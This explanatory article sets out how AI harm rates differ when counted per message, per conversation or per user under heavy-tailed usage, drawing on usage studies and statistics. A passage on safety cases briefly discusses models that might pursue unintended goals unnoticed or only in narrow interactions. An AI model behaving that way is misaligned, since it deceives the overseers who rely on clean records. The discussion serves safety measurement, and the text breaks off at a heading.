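# Counting AI Harms per User or per Interaction When a Few Users Do Most of the Using

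## What does it mean to count per user or per interaction?

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots publish figures on how often something goes wrong. Each figure is a count of bad outcomes, such as harmful replies, divided by a count of messages, conversations or people. Because some people use these systems far more than others, the rate per message and the rate per person can differ greatly, even for the same system in the same week. OpenAI has published both kinds. Gizmodo quoted the company's figures on signs of mental health emergencies among ChatGPT users, which included one percentage for "users active in a given week" and another for "messages".

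Ana and Ben are a chatbot's only users in a given week. Ana sends 10 messages and Ben sends 1,000, and one of those 1,010 messages gets a harmful reply, which is the event being counted. The *per-message rate* is the number of events divided by the number of messages, here 1 in 1,010, or about 0.1%. The *weekly per-user rate* is the share of people active in a week who have at least one event that week, here one of two, or 50%.

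Both figures are correct. The 0.1% is the failure rate per message, so a reader can use it to estimate how many failures another million messages of the same mix would bring, but not whether those failures would fall on one person or on thousands. The 50% is the share of that week's users who had at least one failure, and it doesn't measure how often any of them had one. If Ben had received 400 harmful replies instead of one, the weekly per-user rate would still be 50%, while the per-message rate would have risen to about 40%.

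A third figure, the *user-weighted average*, is the average of each person's own per-message failure rate, with every person counting equally. It is the chance of hitting a failure when picking a person at random and then one of that person's messages at random. Unlike the other two figures, it depends on who had the bad message.

| Figure | Calculation | If Ana had the bad message | If Ben had it |
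|---|---|---|---|
| Per-message rate | 1 ÷ 1,010 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Weekly per-user rate | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% | 50% |
| User-weighted average | mean of Ana's rate and Ben's rate | 5% | 0.05% |

### Messages, conversations and sessions

"Interaction" can mean a message or a conversation, so a "per interaction" figure is hard to use unless its author says which. A message is a single text that a user sends or the system returns. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) defines a conversation as a series of messages between the user and the chatbot. The choice affects the rate even without counting by user. Suppose the 1,010 messages fall into 101 conversations of ten messages each. The single failure then gives a per-conversation rate (the share of conversations with a failure) of about 1%, ten times the per-message rate.

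A message also does not always make sense alone. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more" after asking for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Their automated classifier therefore uses up to ten earlier messages as context when it labels each message. A failure that an analyst attributes to one message may have developed over several.

A session is a continuous stretch of use by one user, and it may include one conversation or several. Logs don't show when a person stopped, so researchers choose a time limit and start a new session when a gap in activity exceeds it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of web traffic, starts a new ChatGPT session when more than an hour passes between a household's loads of the same conversation, and also tries limits of thirty minutes and five hours. This definition is narrower than the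 usual one because a session can't span two conversations, and it tracks households rather than individual people.

An event is whatever the analyst counts. It can be something the user does, such as writing a message that shows suicidal intent, or something the system does, such as giving a harmful response. The two need separate figures because a high rate of suicidal messages is evidence about who is using the system and what state they are in, and the model may have answered every one of those messages well.

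Exposure is the quantity of use in which an event could have occurred. For Ana and Ben, it can be counted as 1,010 messages, 101 conversations, or two user-weeks (a user-week is one person active for one week). Exposure can be much smaller for a specific kind of event. If the event is bad medical advice and Ben spent 990 of his messages on computer code, those messages gave the system almost no opportunity to fail in that way, and including them in the denominator makes the rate misleadingly low.

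Whoever assembles the data also decides whose use counts as exposure. The main message sample that Chatterji and colleagues classified leaves out people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of what people use ChatGPT for, but a misuse rate taken from the same sample would miss many of the people most likely to have misused it. Whoever assembles the data must also decide whether to count inactive accounts. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which follows companies with a ChatGPT Enterprise subscription week by week, keeps a company in the data with zero use in weeks when nobody there used the product. A weekly per-user rate normally leaves out anyone who was inactive that week, and including them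 would lower the rate without making anyone safer.

How researchers sample messages can determine whether a failure rate is weighted by message or by user. For one part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. The first represents each user in proportion to how many messages they sent, so someone like Ben would supply a hundred times as many messages as someone like Ana. The second includes at most six messages from any user. The share of failures in the first sample would estimate a per-message rate, while the share in the second would be much closer to a user-weighted average. A reader who saw only "percent of sampled messages" could not tell which sample it came from.

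### Accounts and people

Per-user figures almost always count accounts, browsers or network addresses and treat each as a person. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of ChatGPT accounts to be somewhat higher than the number of people, because one person may log in with two email addresses, and a logged-out visitor who clears their cookies, or who uses a second device in the same week, is counted as a new person. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* undercounts people instead, because it uses households and counts two people who live together as one unit.

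Datasets differ in how reliably they identify individual users, sometimes within one paper. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) follows users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through account logins combined with cookies. It repeats the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where the only identifier available is a scrambled form of the user's internet address. The paper calls these addresses "users" for simplicity and warns that this method is far less reliable. Some of the WildChat "users" also behaved like programs, sending large numbers of prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. The paper cuts the data off at September 2024 to avoid most of that traffic.

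The gap is widest where a company builds its own product on somebody else's model. The company connects through an API, which lets one program call another, and identifies itself with a key. One key may carry the messages of a single programmer or of a hundred thousand customers. OpenAI asks such companies to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled username or email address that marks the individual user, but its *Safety best practices* describe these identifiers as recommended, "not required". For visitors who have not logged in, a company may send a session ID instead, so a person who comes back three times can look like three people. The identifiers also do not carry over automatically from one API to another, so the company has to pass the same value each time. A model developer that counts users across its API business relies on its customers to send these identifiers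 correctly.

In the example of Ana and Ben, splitting accounts lowers the per-user rate and sharing one raises it. If Ben spreads his messages over four accounts, the data show five "users", one of whom had an event, and the weekly per-user rate drops from 50% to 20%. If Ana and Ben share a login, there is one "user" and the rate is 100%. The per-message rate stays at 1 in 1,010 in both cases. This stability is an advantage of counting messages, but it comes from ignoring who sent them. Split accounts also make use look less concentrated than it is, because one very heavy user appears as several moderate ones. A shared account or API key can make several people look like one heavy user.

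### The time window

A per-user rate also needs a time period. Over a longer period, each person has more chances to encounter at least one failure, so weekly and yearly rates for the same users will differ.

Epidemiologists dealt with this problem long ago. YHEC's *Prevalence* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy, distinguishes point prevalence, the share of a population with a condition at one moment, from period prevalence, the share who have it at any time during a stated period, whether the case is new or old. The weekly per-user rate is a period prevalence with a one-week window, so strictly it is not a rate. In *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Occurrence*, Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts (2013) reserve "rate" for the number of people who develop a condition per unit of time at risk, and use "risk" for the share who develop it over a given follow-up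 period. Publications on AI mostly use "rate" for all of these measures, so readers have to look for the time window themselves.

It is tempting to turn a weekly figure into a yearly one by multiplying by 52. Take 1,000 people who all use a system in every week of the year, and suppose that ten of them have an event each week. The weekly per-user rate is 1%. How many have had an event by the end of the year depends on whether they are the same ten:

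- If the same ten people are affected every week, the yearly rate is 1%.
- If each affected person has events for ten weeks running and then stops for good, with one new person starting each week, 61 people have had an event by the end of the year, or 6.1%.
- If chance picks ten of the 1,000 afresh each week, the yearly rate is about 41%.
- If nobody is ever affected in two different weeks, it is 52%, and only here does the multiplication work.

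The weekly figure is identical in all four cases. According to YHEC, when a condition is uncommon and its level is steady, prevalence equals incidence (the flow of new cases) times average duration. In the ten-week case, new cases at 0.1% a week, lasting ten weeks each, give 1%. Working out the rate of new cases from the 1% requires knowing how long people stay affected, which means following the same users from week to week. Use of AI systems is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of users accounts for a large share of the total, so some of the same people are likely to turn up week after week.

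The denominator also depends on the length of the period, because more people use a service over a year than in any one week. If 4,000 people used the system during the year, with 1,000 active each week, and the same ten people had all the events every week, the yearly per-user rate would be 0.25%, below the weekly rate of 1%. The per-message rate doesn't have this problem. Its yearly value is the year's events divided by the year's messages, which is an average of the weekly rates weighted by the number of messages, so it can never be higher than the rate in the worst week.

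### Safety cases and the record of past use

The choice of unit matters when a developer uses one of these figures to argue that a system is safe. The formal version of this is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, and safety engineers expect a safety case to stay in force from the start of development until the system is retired. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the idea to the most capable AI models, divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to concern outcomes, so showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not enough.

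Measuring an outcome requires choosing a unit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a template for arguing, in part, that the risk rate *r*, measured after the developer has put its safeguards in place, is no higher than a threshold *t*, within a statistical confidence interval. If *t* is 1%, Ana and Ben's chatbot passes at 0.1% per message but fails at 50% per user per week. The confidence interval also depends on the unit, because the data cover 1,010 messages but only two users.

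Tests before release can provide some of the evidence in a safety case, but testers only try what they think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Failures like these are a reason to treat real use as evidence of how a model tends to behave.

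A developer can also cite an *incident-free record*, a period of deployment in which nobody detected an event of a given kind. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its earlier models had been widely used, including for fairly high-stakes work, and Anthropic reasoned that if any of them had consistently pursued goals its developers did not intend, warning signs would probably have appeared. It had seen none, and concluded that its usual way of building models tends not to produce such goals. Because Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, Anthropic thought it very unlikely to have such goals either. Incidents can also lead a developer to raise its estimate of risk. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models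 in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic limited its argument to new models that are trained similarly to one already in use and are not dramatically more capable, and to cases where it has had a good view of how people used the older model. A model that misbehaved only in ways nobody noticed would leave the same clean record as one that behaved well. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for current models but did not rule it out. It also thought its argument was somewhat weaker against a model that adopts a dangerous goal in a narrow subset of interactions and behaves normally in the rest.

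That last weakness depends partly on the unit used to measure use. Anthropic claims that its models had been in use "widely enough" for warning signs to show, but use can be measured in messages, people or kinds of task. If only a few customers ever give a model the kind of work that would bring out the dangerous goal, billions of messages from everyone else add almost nothing to the chance of having seen that goal.

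## How unevenly is AI use spread across users?

In the example of Ana and Ben, one user sent 99% of the messages. A real service may have millions of users, so analysts need a compact measure of how unevenly use is spread among them. The simplest is a top share, the percentage of all messages sent by the most active 1% or 10% of users.

A Lorenz curve shows every top share at once. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the content requests that users post on the site Civitai, ranks users from most to least active and plots the cumulative share of requests against the cumulative share of users. If everyone posted equally often, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more a few users dominate, the more steeply it rises at the start. The Gini coefficient condenses the curve into one number:

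G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of requests from user i, and n is the number of users. A value of 0 means that all users make the same number of requests, and a value near 1 means that one user makes almost all of them.

The Gini coefficient can mislead when there are few users. Ana and Ben differ by 990 messages, which the formula counts twice, so G is 1,980 ÷ 4,040, or 0.49. The maximum for two users is 0.5, so their use is almost as unequal as possible, even though 0.49 looks moderate. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025), a study of Reddit comments, therefore divides each community's coefficient by the highest value possible for its size. For safety questions, a top share is usually more useful because a Gini coefficient doesn't show how few people account for most of the use.

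### Power laws and small samples

Heavy-tailed distributions often resemble a power law, in which the share of users who send more than x messages is proportional to 1/xᵃ for some constant a. Each time x doubles, the number of users above it drops by the same factor, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. If a is greater than 1, the most active fraction p of users sends a share p^(1 − 1/a) of all messages.

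| Value of a | Share sent by the top 10% | Share sent by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 40% |

Small samples give poor estimates of such distributions. Suppose one user in 1,000 runs a program that sends 10,000 messages a week, and everyone else sends 10. The true mean is about 20 messages a week, and the top 1% of users send about half of the total. A researcher who samples 100 users has a 90% chance of including no heavy users, and would then report a mean of 10 and a top-1% share of 1%. If the sample includes one heavy user, the mean jumps to 110 and the top-1% share to 91%. No sample of 100 users can give a mean close to 20. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 heavy users, and its mean would usually fall between 18 and 22.

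Under a power law, larger samples also help less than researchers may expect. With ordinary data, halving the error of a mean takes four times as many users. With a power law, it takes about eight times as many if the tail exponent a is 1.5, and about 32 times if a is 1.25. Most small samples understate both the mean and the top users' share of use, because they miss the rare, heaviest users.

Real use usually has an upper limit. Analysts allow for this with an exponential cut-off, an extra term that makes users above a certain level of use much rarer than the power law alone would predict. The usual statistical estimates then work again, but only in samples large enough to include many users near the cut-off.

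### What a mean leaves out

By July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million weekly users were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, a mean of about 26 per user. Most users may send close to that number, or use may be much less even. The mean would also be about 26 if nine in ten users sent 5 messages a week and the rest sent about 210, in which case the top 10% would send more than 80% of all messages.

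OpenAI has the data to tell these cases apart, because one of the study's datasets records how many messages each user sent each day. OpenAI's public summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the number of weekly users but not how the messages were divided among them.

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released more detailed data from a platform that hosts AI models for programs and people to call. The data cover a year of traffic, with 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The mean is more than 19,000 requests per user, but most users sent relatively few and a small number sent very many. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heaviest "users" may be automated applications or services that pass on other people's requests. The data are unsampled and include anonymised user identifiers, so anyone can calculate the full distribution of requests across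 users.

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ServeGen* that 29 of 2,412 Alibaba Cloud clients made 90% of the requests to one model over 48 hours. That is 1.2% of clients, but not of people, since a client can be an app. They also traced most of the sudden changes in traffic to a few top clients, while most of the others stayed stable. The failure rate per request on a service like this can therefore rise without any change in the model, because one large client with unusual requests sent more of them that week.

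How concentrated AI use looks also depends on what the analyst counts. AI companies often count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) examines one day of traffic in which requests with more than 32,000 input tokens made up about 4% to 8% of all requests but supplied 32% to 54% of the input tokens. Someone who sends a few very long documents therefore counts as a heavy user by tokens despite making few requests.

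Use is also uneven across tasks. *How Organizations Use AI* measures each task in ChatGPT Enterprise by the share of weekly users who did it at least once and by its share of messages. Documentation, technical work and drafting messages to other people make up much of the message volume. Many users ask legal and tax questions, but these take up comparatively few messages, so a random sample of messages would contain little evidence about the quality of the legal advice many people received.

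### Heavy and light users of Bing Copilot

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested whether heavy and light users behave alike, using English-language conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. If the two groups differed only in how many messages they sent, unequal use would be mainly an arithmetic problem.

Users' activity levels, defined as the number of days on which each person had a conversation, followed a power law with an exponential cut-off. Some cut-off was inevitable, since the six months studied had only 183 days. Messages are probably spread even more unequally than active days, because people who were active on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages in each.

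Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 250 users who had been active on exactly one day, about 250 who had been active on two, and so on up to 49, plus a last group active on 50 days or more. Their sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They chose this design to get enough heavy users for a fair comparison with lighter ones, since a simple random sample would have consisted mostly of people who came once or twice. But the pooled sample doesn't resemble the real user base, so it can't be used to estimate the share of use that comes from the heaviest users.

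The groups differed on every dimension the study measured. Programming accounted for 5.1% of conversations among people active on 1 to 10 days and 8.9% among people active on 26 days or more. Health and medicine rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, while travel fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. Heavy users wrote longer sentences and appeared to complete more of their tasks. The finding about task completion is weak, because an AI model judged whether each task was complete, and two human annotators checking a sample of its judgements agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The model often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had no real task, such as when someone only typed "Hi". The categories are also too coarse to show whether heavy users rely on the chatbot more for emotional support.

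To test whether heavy users became different through practice, Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days. People's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and their task completion rose by 0% to 2%. Differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as these individual changes, and people who later became heavy users already stood out in their early conversations.

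The user base as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, sometimes in the opposite direction. User messages per conversation grew about 1.5-fold overall during the six months, but fell among people active on 11 to 25 days as they kept using the product. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the difference to new users arriving with different habits. When they grouped people active on one to four days by when they had started, the later starters showed the same trends as the whole user base.

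This makes it risky to estimate heavy users' failure rate from light users' conversations or from heavy users' share of the total, so an analyst has to measure it directly. However, to find people who were probably new, the study excluded everyone who had used Bing Copilot in the first three months of 2024, which must have removed most of the established heavy users. Someone who started in September could be active on at most 30 days, so who counted as heavy depended partly on when they joined. Group averages would also hide individuals who changed a lot in different directions.

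### Why WildChat is not a sample of typical users

Few outside researchers can see a commercial chatbot's logs, so many rely on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered people free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Researchers have since used WildChat to study how people behave with chatbots, to train models and to build tests for them.

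Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found that its users most resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot. On a measure where 0 means two groups have an identical mix of tasks, WildChat scored 0.34 against Copilot's light users and 0.26 against its heavy users. Even among people who appeared in WildChat on only a few days, programming made up 14.5% of conversations, compared with 5.1% for light users of Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6%, compared with 3.5%.

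Much of the WildChat collection comes from reused prompts rather than ordinary conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson classified 39% of its conversations as "templated", meaning that at least 100 conversations began with exactly the same 500 characters. The most common template, a set of instructions for a chatbot character in an online game group, appears about 200,000 times and accounts for 6.3% of the collection. Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, when the main analysis ends.

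Conversations in WildChat were also spread very unevenly across network addresses. Before their analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that were probably shared networks, because they either had more than 161 conversations or spanned too many countries, states or languages. These addresses made up about 0.17% of the total but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, or 21%. The most active 0.17% of addresses must therefore have accounted for at least that share.

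A failure rate estimated from WildChat can therefore be too high or too low. A harmful reply that occurs in 1% of creative-writing conversations and nowhere else would appear in about 0.22% of conversations among light users of WildChat, but in about 0.035%, or one sixth as many, among light users of Bing Copilot. WildChat would underestimate the rate of a failure that occurs only in travel advice by a factor of about five.

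Templates distort the rate further. If ordinary conversations fail 1% of the time and templated ones never do, the rate for the whole collection is 0.61%. If instead the most common template, which may come from one programmer's script, triggered a failure every time, it alone would produce a rate of 6.3%.

Researchers can remove the templates they detect, but the definition of a template is strict, and Hicke and Tomlinson still found abnormally high traffic after applying it. Limiting the number of conversations per address doesn't solve the problem either, because WildChat's light users also differ from Copilot's. WildChat is still useful for finding kinds of failure and comparing models on the same prompts, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an ordinary user encounters a failure.

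### Coding agents

Agents are AI systems that can take actions such as editing files and running commands. Their use is harder to measure because one instruction can start an hour of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's programming agent, partly by timing each turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline may be partly due to new users, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Because these are percentiles of turns rather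 than users, they don't show whether the longest turns came from a few enthusiasts or from many people who each ran one occasionally.

The study also measured how closely people supervise the agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

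The experienced users in this comparison were also very heavy users. The comparison includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day or more. Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, and notes that people may also be adjusting the default settings to suit them. Given the Bing Copilot results, it is also possible that people who become heavy users were more willing to let the agent run from the beginning. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations.

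Unsupervised work is likely to be more concentrated among a few users than AI use in general. Suppose one experienced user runs 100 sessions a week and uses automatic approval in 40% of them, while ten new users run two sessions each and use it in 20%. The experienced user accounts for 83% of all sessions and 91% of those in which nobody approves the individual steps.

In a later report, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user. Like the ChatGPT figure, this is a mean, so a minority who use the tool all day could pull it far above the hours most users spend.

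*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied people on personal plans who had used ChatGPT or OpenAI's agent, Codex, in the 28 days to June 11, 2026. Fewer than 1% of them had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens across the two products. The top 1% of these users must therefore account for at least 16.5% of output tokens. The true share could be much higher, but OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT and Codex and Anthropic's studies of Claude Code don't give the full distribution of use across users needed to calculate it.

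Johnston and colleagues also show how much an average across users can differ from a share of total output. At companies that use OpenAI's products, the average engineer got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Most people in both groups barely used Codex, and those who did use it generated far more text than their colleagues.

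The widest reported gap is inside OpenAI, where employees have no usage limits. On June 11, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, daily running times were much lower, and about two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time in the week studied. Chatbot users can type for only so many hours a day, which limits their use. Someone running agents in parallel can go far beyond that limit, so the top users' share of total use could grow even if the number of heavy users doesn't.

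## Why do the two rates come apart?

Heavy users can make the per-message rate and the weekly per-user rate differ in two ways. They have more chances to encounter a failure, and each of their messages may be riskier or safer than other people's. An invented service with 1,000 users, where every quantity is known, lets us separate the two effects.

| Group | Users | Messages per user per week | Messages in total | Share of messages |
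|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 23.7% |
| Medium | 90 | 100 | 9,000 | 23.7% |
| Heavy | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 52.6% |

The service handles 38,000 messages a week, a mean of 38 per user, and the top 1% of users send 53% of them. It produces an average of 3.8 harmful replies a week, so the per-message rate is 0.01%.

### From each user's risk to the overall rates

Let m be the number of messages a user sends in the week, and p the chance that any one of them gets a harmful reply. Both can differ from user to user. Each user can expect m × p harmful replies. Adding these up over all users and dividing by the total number of messages gives the per-message rate. Dividing both totals by the number of users leaves the result unchanged:

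per-message rate = mean(m × p) ÷ mean(m)

The per-interaction rate is the average number of harmful replies per user divided by the average number of messages per user. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) rewrites a website's click-through rate in the same way, as clicks per user divided by page views per user, because users are independent of each other but page views by the same person are not.

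The user-weighted average is simply mean(p), since every user's risk counts once. It differs from the per-message rate by a term that depends on covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together:

cov(m, p) = mean(m × p) − mean(m) × mean(p)

Solving this for mean(m × p) and dividing by mean(m) gives:

per-message rate = mean(p) + cov(m, p) ÷ mean(m)

If heavier users run a higher risk per message, the covariance is positive and the per-message rate is above the user-weighted average. If lighter users run the higher risk, the covariance is negative and the per-message rate is below that average. If the risk per message, p, is the same for everyone, the covariance is zero and the two rates are equal, however unevenly people use the service.

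The weekly per-user rate needs a different calculation. A message passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If a user's messages fail independently of each other, all m of them pass with probability (1 − p)^m, and the chance of at least one harmful reply is whatever remains. Averaging over users gives:

weekly per-user rate = mean(1 − (1 − p)^m)

When p is 0.01%, the chance of at least one harmful reply in the week is 0.1% for a light user, 1% for a medium user and 18% for a heavy user. Unequal use therefore affects this rate even when every message carries the same risk.

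The weekly per-user rate can be at most mean(m) times the per-message rate, because each harmful reply goes to one user and so the number of users affected can't exceed the number of harmful replies. Here that limit is 38 × 0.01%, or 0.38%. For ChatGPT in July 2025, which averaged about 26 messages per weekly user, the limit was about 26 times the per-message rate for the same event.

### Three ways to distribute the same harm

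The same 3.8 harmful replies a week can fall on users in very different ways.

**In Case A, every message carries the same risk.** If p is 0.01% for everyone, we expect 0.9 light users, 0.9 medium users and 1.8 heavy users to get at least one harmful reply that week. That is 3.6 people, or 0.36% of the total, and half of them are among the ten heaviest users. A heavy user is about 180 times as likely as a light user to get a harmful reply, only because they send more messages.

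**In Case B, only the ten heavy users are at risk.** Their p is 3.8 ÷ 20,000, or 0.019%, and everyone else's is zero. Each heavy user has a 32% chance of at least one harmful reply, so the expected number of people affected is 3.2, or 0.32% of users.

**In Case C, one heavy user has all the risk.** That person's p is 3.8 ÷ 2,000, or 0.19%, which gives them a 98% chance of at least one harmful reply in the week. Nobody else is at risk, so the weekly per-user rate is about 0.10%.

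| Case | Per-message rate | User-weighted average | Weekly per-user rate | Weekly chance for a heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.36% | 18% each |
| B | 0.010% | 0.00019% | 0.32% | 32% each |
| C | 0.010% | 0.00019% | 0.10% | 98% for one, none for nine |

Between A and B, the risk to 990 people disappears and the risk to the other ten nearly doubles. The weekly per-user rate drops by less than half a person a week, which chance variation would easily hide. The user-weighted average falls by a factor of more than 50, but it is identical in B and C. All ten heavy users send the same number of messages, so moving risk from nine of them onto the tenth changes neither mean(p) nor mean(m × p).

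The weekly per-user rates in cases A and B were almost equal, but measuring over a longer period separates them much better. If the same 1,000 people kept up the same habits for a year, case A would affect about 92 of them (9.2%), including 46 light users. Case B would affect ten (1.0%) and case C one (0.1%).

The weekly per-user rate also becomes less sensitive as failures become more common. If p in case A rose tenfold, to 0.1%, the per-message rate would rise tenfold too, but the weekly per-user rate would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.36% to 2.6%. Heavy users would already have an 86% chance of a harmful reply, and further failures would mostly affect people who had already been counted. Heavy users' share of affected users would fall from a half to a third, even though their risk had risen more than fourfold.

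### A random message and a random user

The per-message rate gives heavy users more weight, an effect statisticians call size bias. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) defines the size-biased version of a quantity by multiplying the probability of each value by the value itself, then dividing by the mean so that the probabilities add up to one. In the invented service, a randomly chosen user has a 1% chance of being a heavy user, while the chance for the sender of a randomly chosen message is 1% × 2,000 ÷ 38, or 53%.

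An earlier version of their paper, *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010), explains the idea with a survey in a cafeteria. Students report how many people sat at their table. Of the students, 20% ate alone, 30% sat at a table of two, 30% at a table of three and 20% at a table of four. With 100 students, there were 20 tables of one, 15 of two, ten of three and five of four, so 40% of the 50 tables had a single diner, even though only 20% of the students ate alone. The average table had 2 people, but the average student sat at a table of 2.5, because larger tables have more students to report them.

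Messages over-represent heavy users in the same way, and far more strongly. The average user sends 38 messages a week, but the size-biased average, which counts each sender once per message, is about 1,079 (the mean of the squares divided by the mean, or 40,990 ÷ 38). Arratia and colleagues also show that users above any threshold send a share of the messages at least as large as their share of the user base. The 10% of the invented users who send more than 50 messages a week send 76% of the total.

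Someone who judges the service by reading random messages will therefore mostly see how it treats heavy users. On-the-spot surveys have the same problem. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) points out that an interviewer in a mall is more likely to meet people who spend longer shopping there.

The bias remains even if we start from the users who had a harmful reply. *On Set Size Distribution Estimation and the Characterization of Large Networks* (2012) considers sampling individual items that belong to sets of different sizes. If each item has a chance p of selection, the sample includes at least one item from a set of size i with probability 1 − (1 − p)^i. The same formula gives a user's weekly risk if we treat the week's replies to that user as the set and each harmful reply as a selected item. In case A, heavy users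 are 1% of all users but 50% of those affected. An investigator who read only the affected users' files could easily conclude that heavy use makes each message more dangerous, which is false in case A.

### When the amount of use carries information about risk

Statisticians face the same choice of weights whenever observations come in groups, or clusters, of unequal size, such as teeth in patients or patients in hospitals. Here a cluster is one user's messages. Cluster size is *informative* if the expected outcome for a random member of a cluster depends on the cluster's size. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, trace this definition to Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001) and Williamson, Datta and Satten (2003), among others. Cluster size is uninformative in case A because p is the same for everyone, but informative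 in B and C because only heavy users are at risk.

In the main example, researchers expose pregnant animals to a toxic substance and check each pup for birth defects. A mother who is especially sensitive to it may have more pups with defects and lose more pups before birth, which leaves a smaller litter. The worst-affected litters then contribute the fewest pups, so the share of all pups that have defects is lower than the average share per litter.

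Something similar could happen on a chatbot if people leave after a bad experience. Suppose ten newcomers join the service in case A, send two messages each, get a harmful reply to the second and never come back. They add ten harmful replies but only 20 messages. The per-message rate rises from 0.010% to 0.036%, while the user-weighted average rises to about 0.50%. In this example, harm causes the low use, and the per-message rate gives almost no weight to the people who left.

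The relation can also run the other way. *Clinical risk prediction models and informative cluster size* (Coley, Walker and colleagues, 2021) used about 1.5 million outpatient mental health visits to build models that predict a suicide attempt within 90 days. People who receive more care are less healthy and more likely to have poor outcomes, so visits over-represent people at high risk. When Coley and colleagues split the data by visit, one person's visits could be in both the training and test sets. A random forest model then scored 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.84 on visits from a later period. At the same cut-off, it flagged 48% of the visits that preceded an attempt in the test set, but only 19% in the later period. When they split the data by person, the test scores were 0.85 to 0.87, close to the later score of 0.85. The split by visit probably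 inflated the score partly because the model learned to recognise frequent patients. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a detector of harmful conversations on messages from users whose other messages were used to train it.

Whether cluster size is informative also depends on what else the analysis takes into account. Suppose 1% of programming conversations on Bing Copilot fail, regardless of who has them, and no other conversations fail. Among programming conversations, heavy and light users then have the same failure rate. But programming makes up a larger share of heavy users' conversations, so the failure rate across all conversations is 0.089% for heavy users and 0.051% for light users, and the per-user and per-conversation averages still differ. *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* (2026) makes this point generally and separates it from the problem of clusters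 so large that a single one can dominate an estimate.

### Two estimates of one number, or two different numbers

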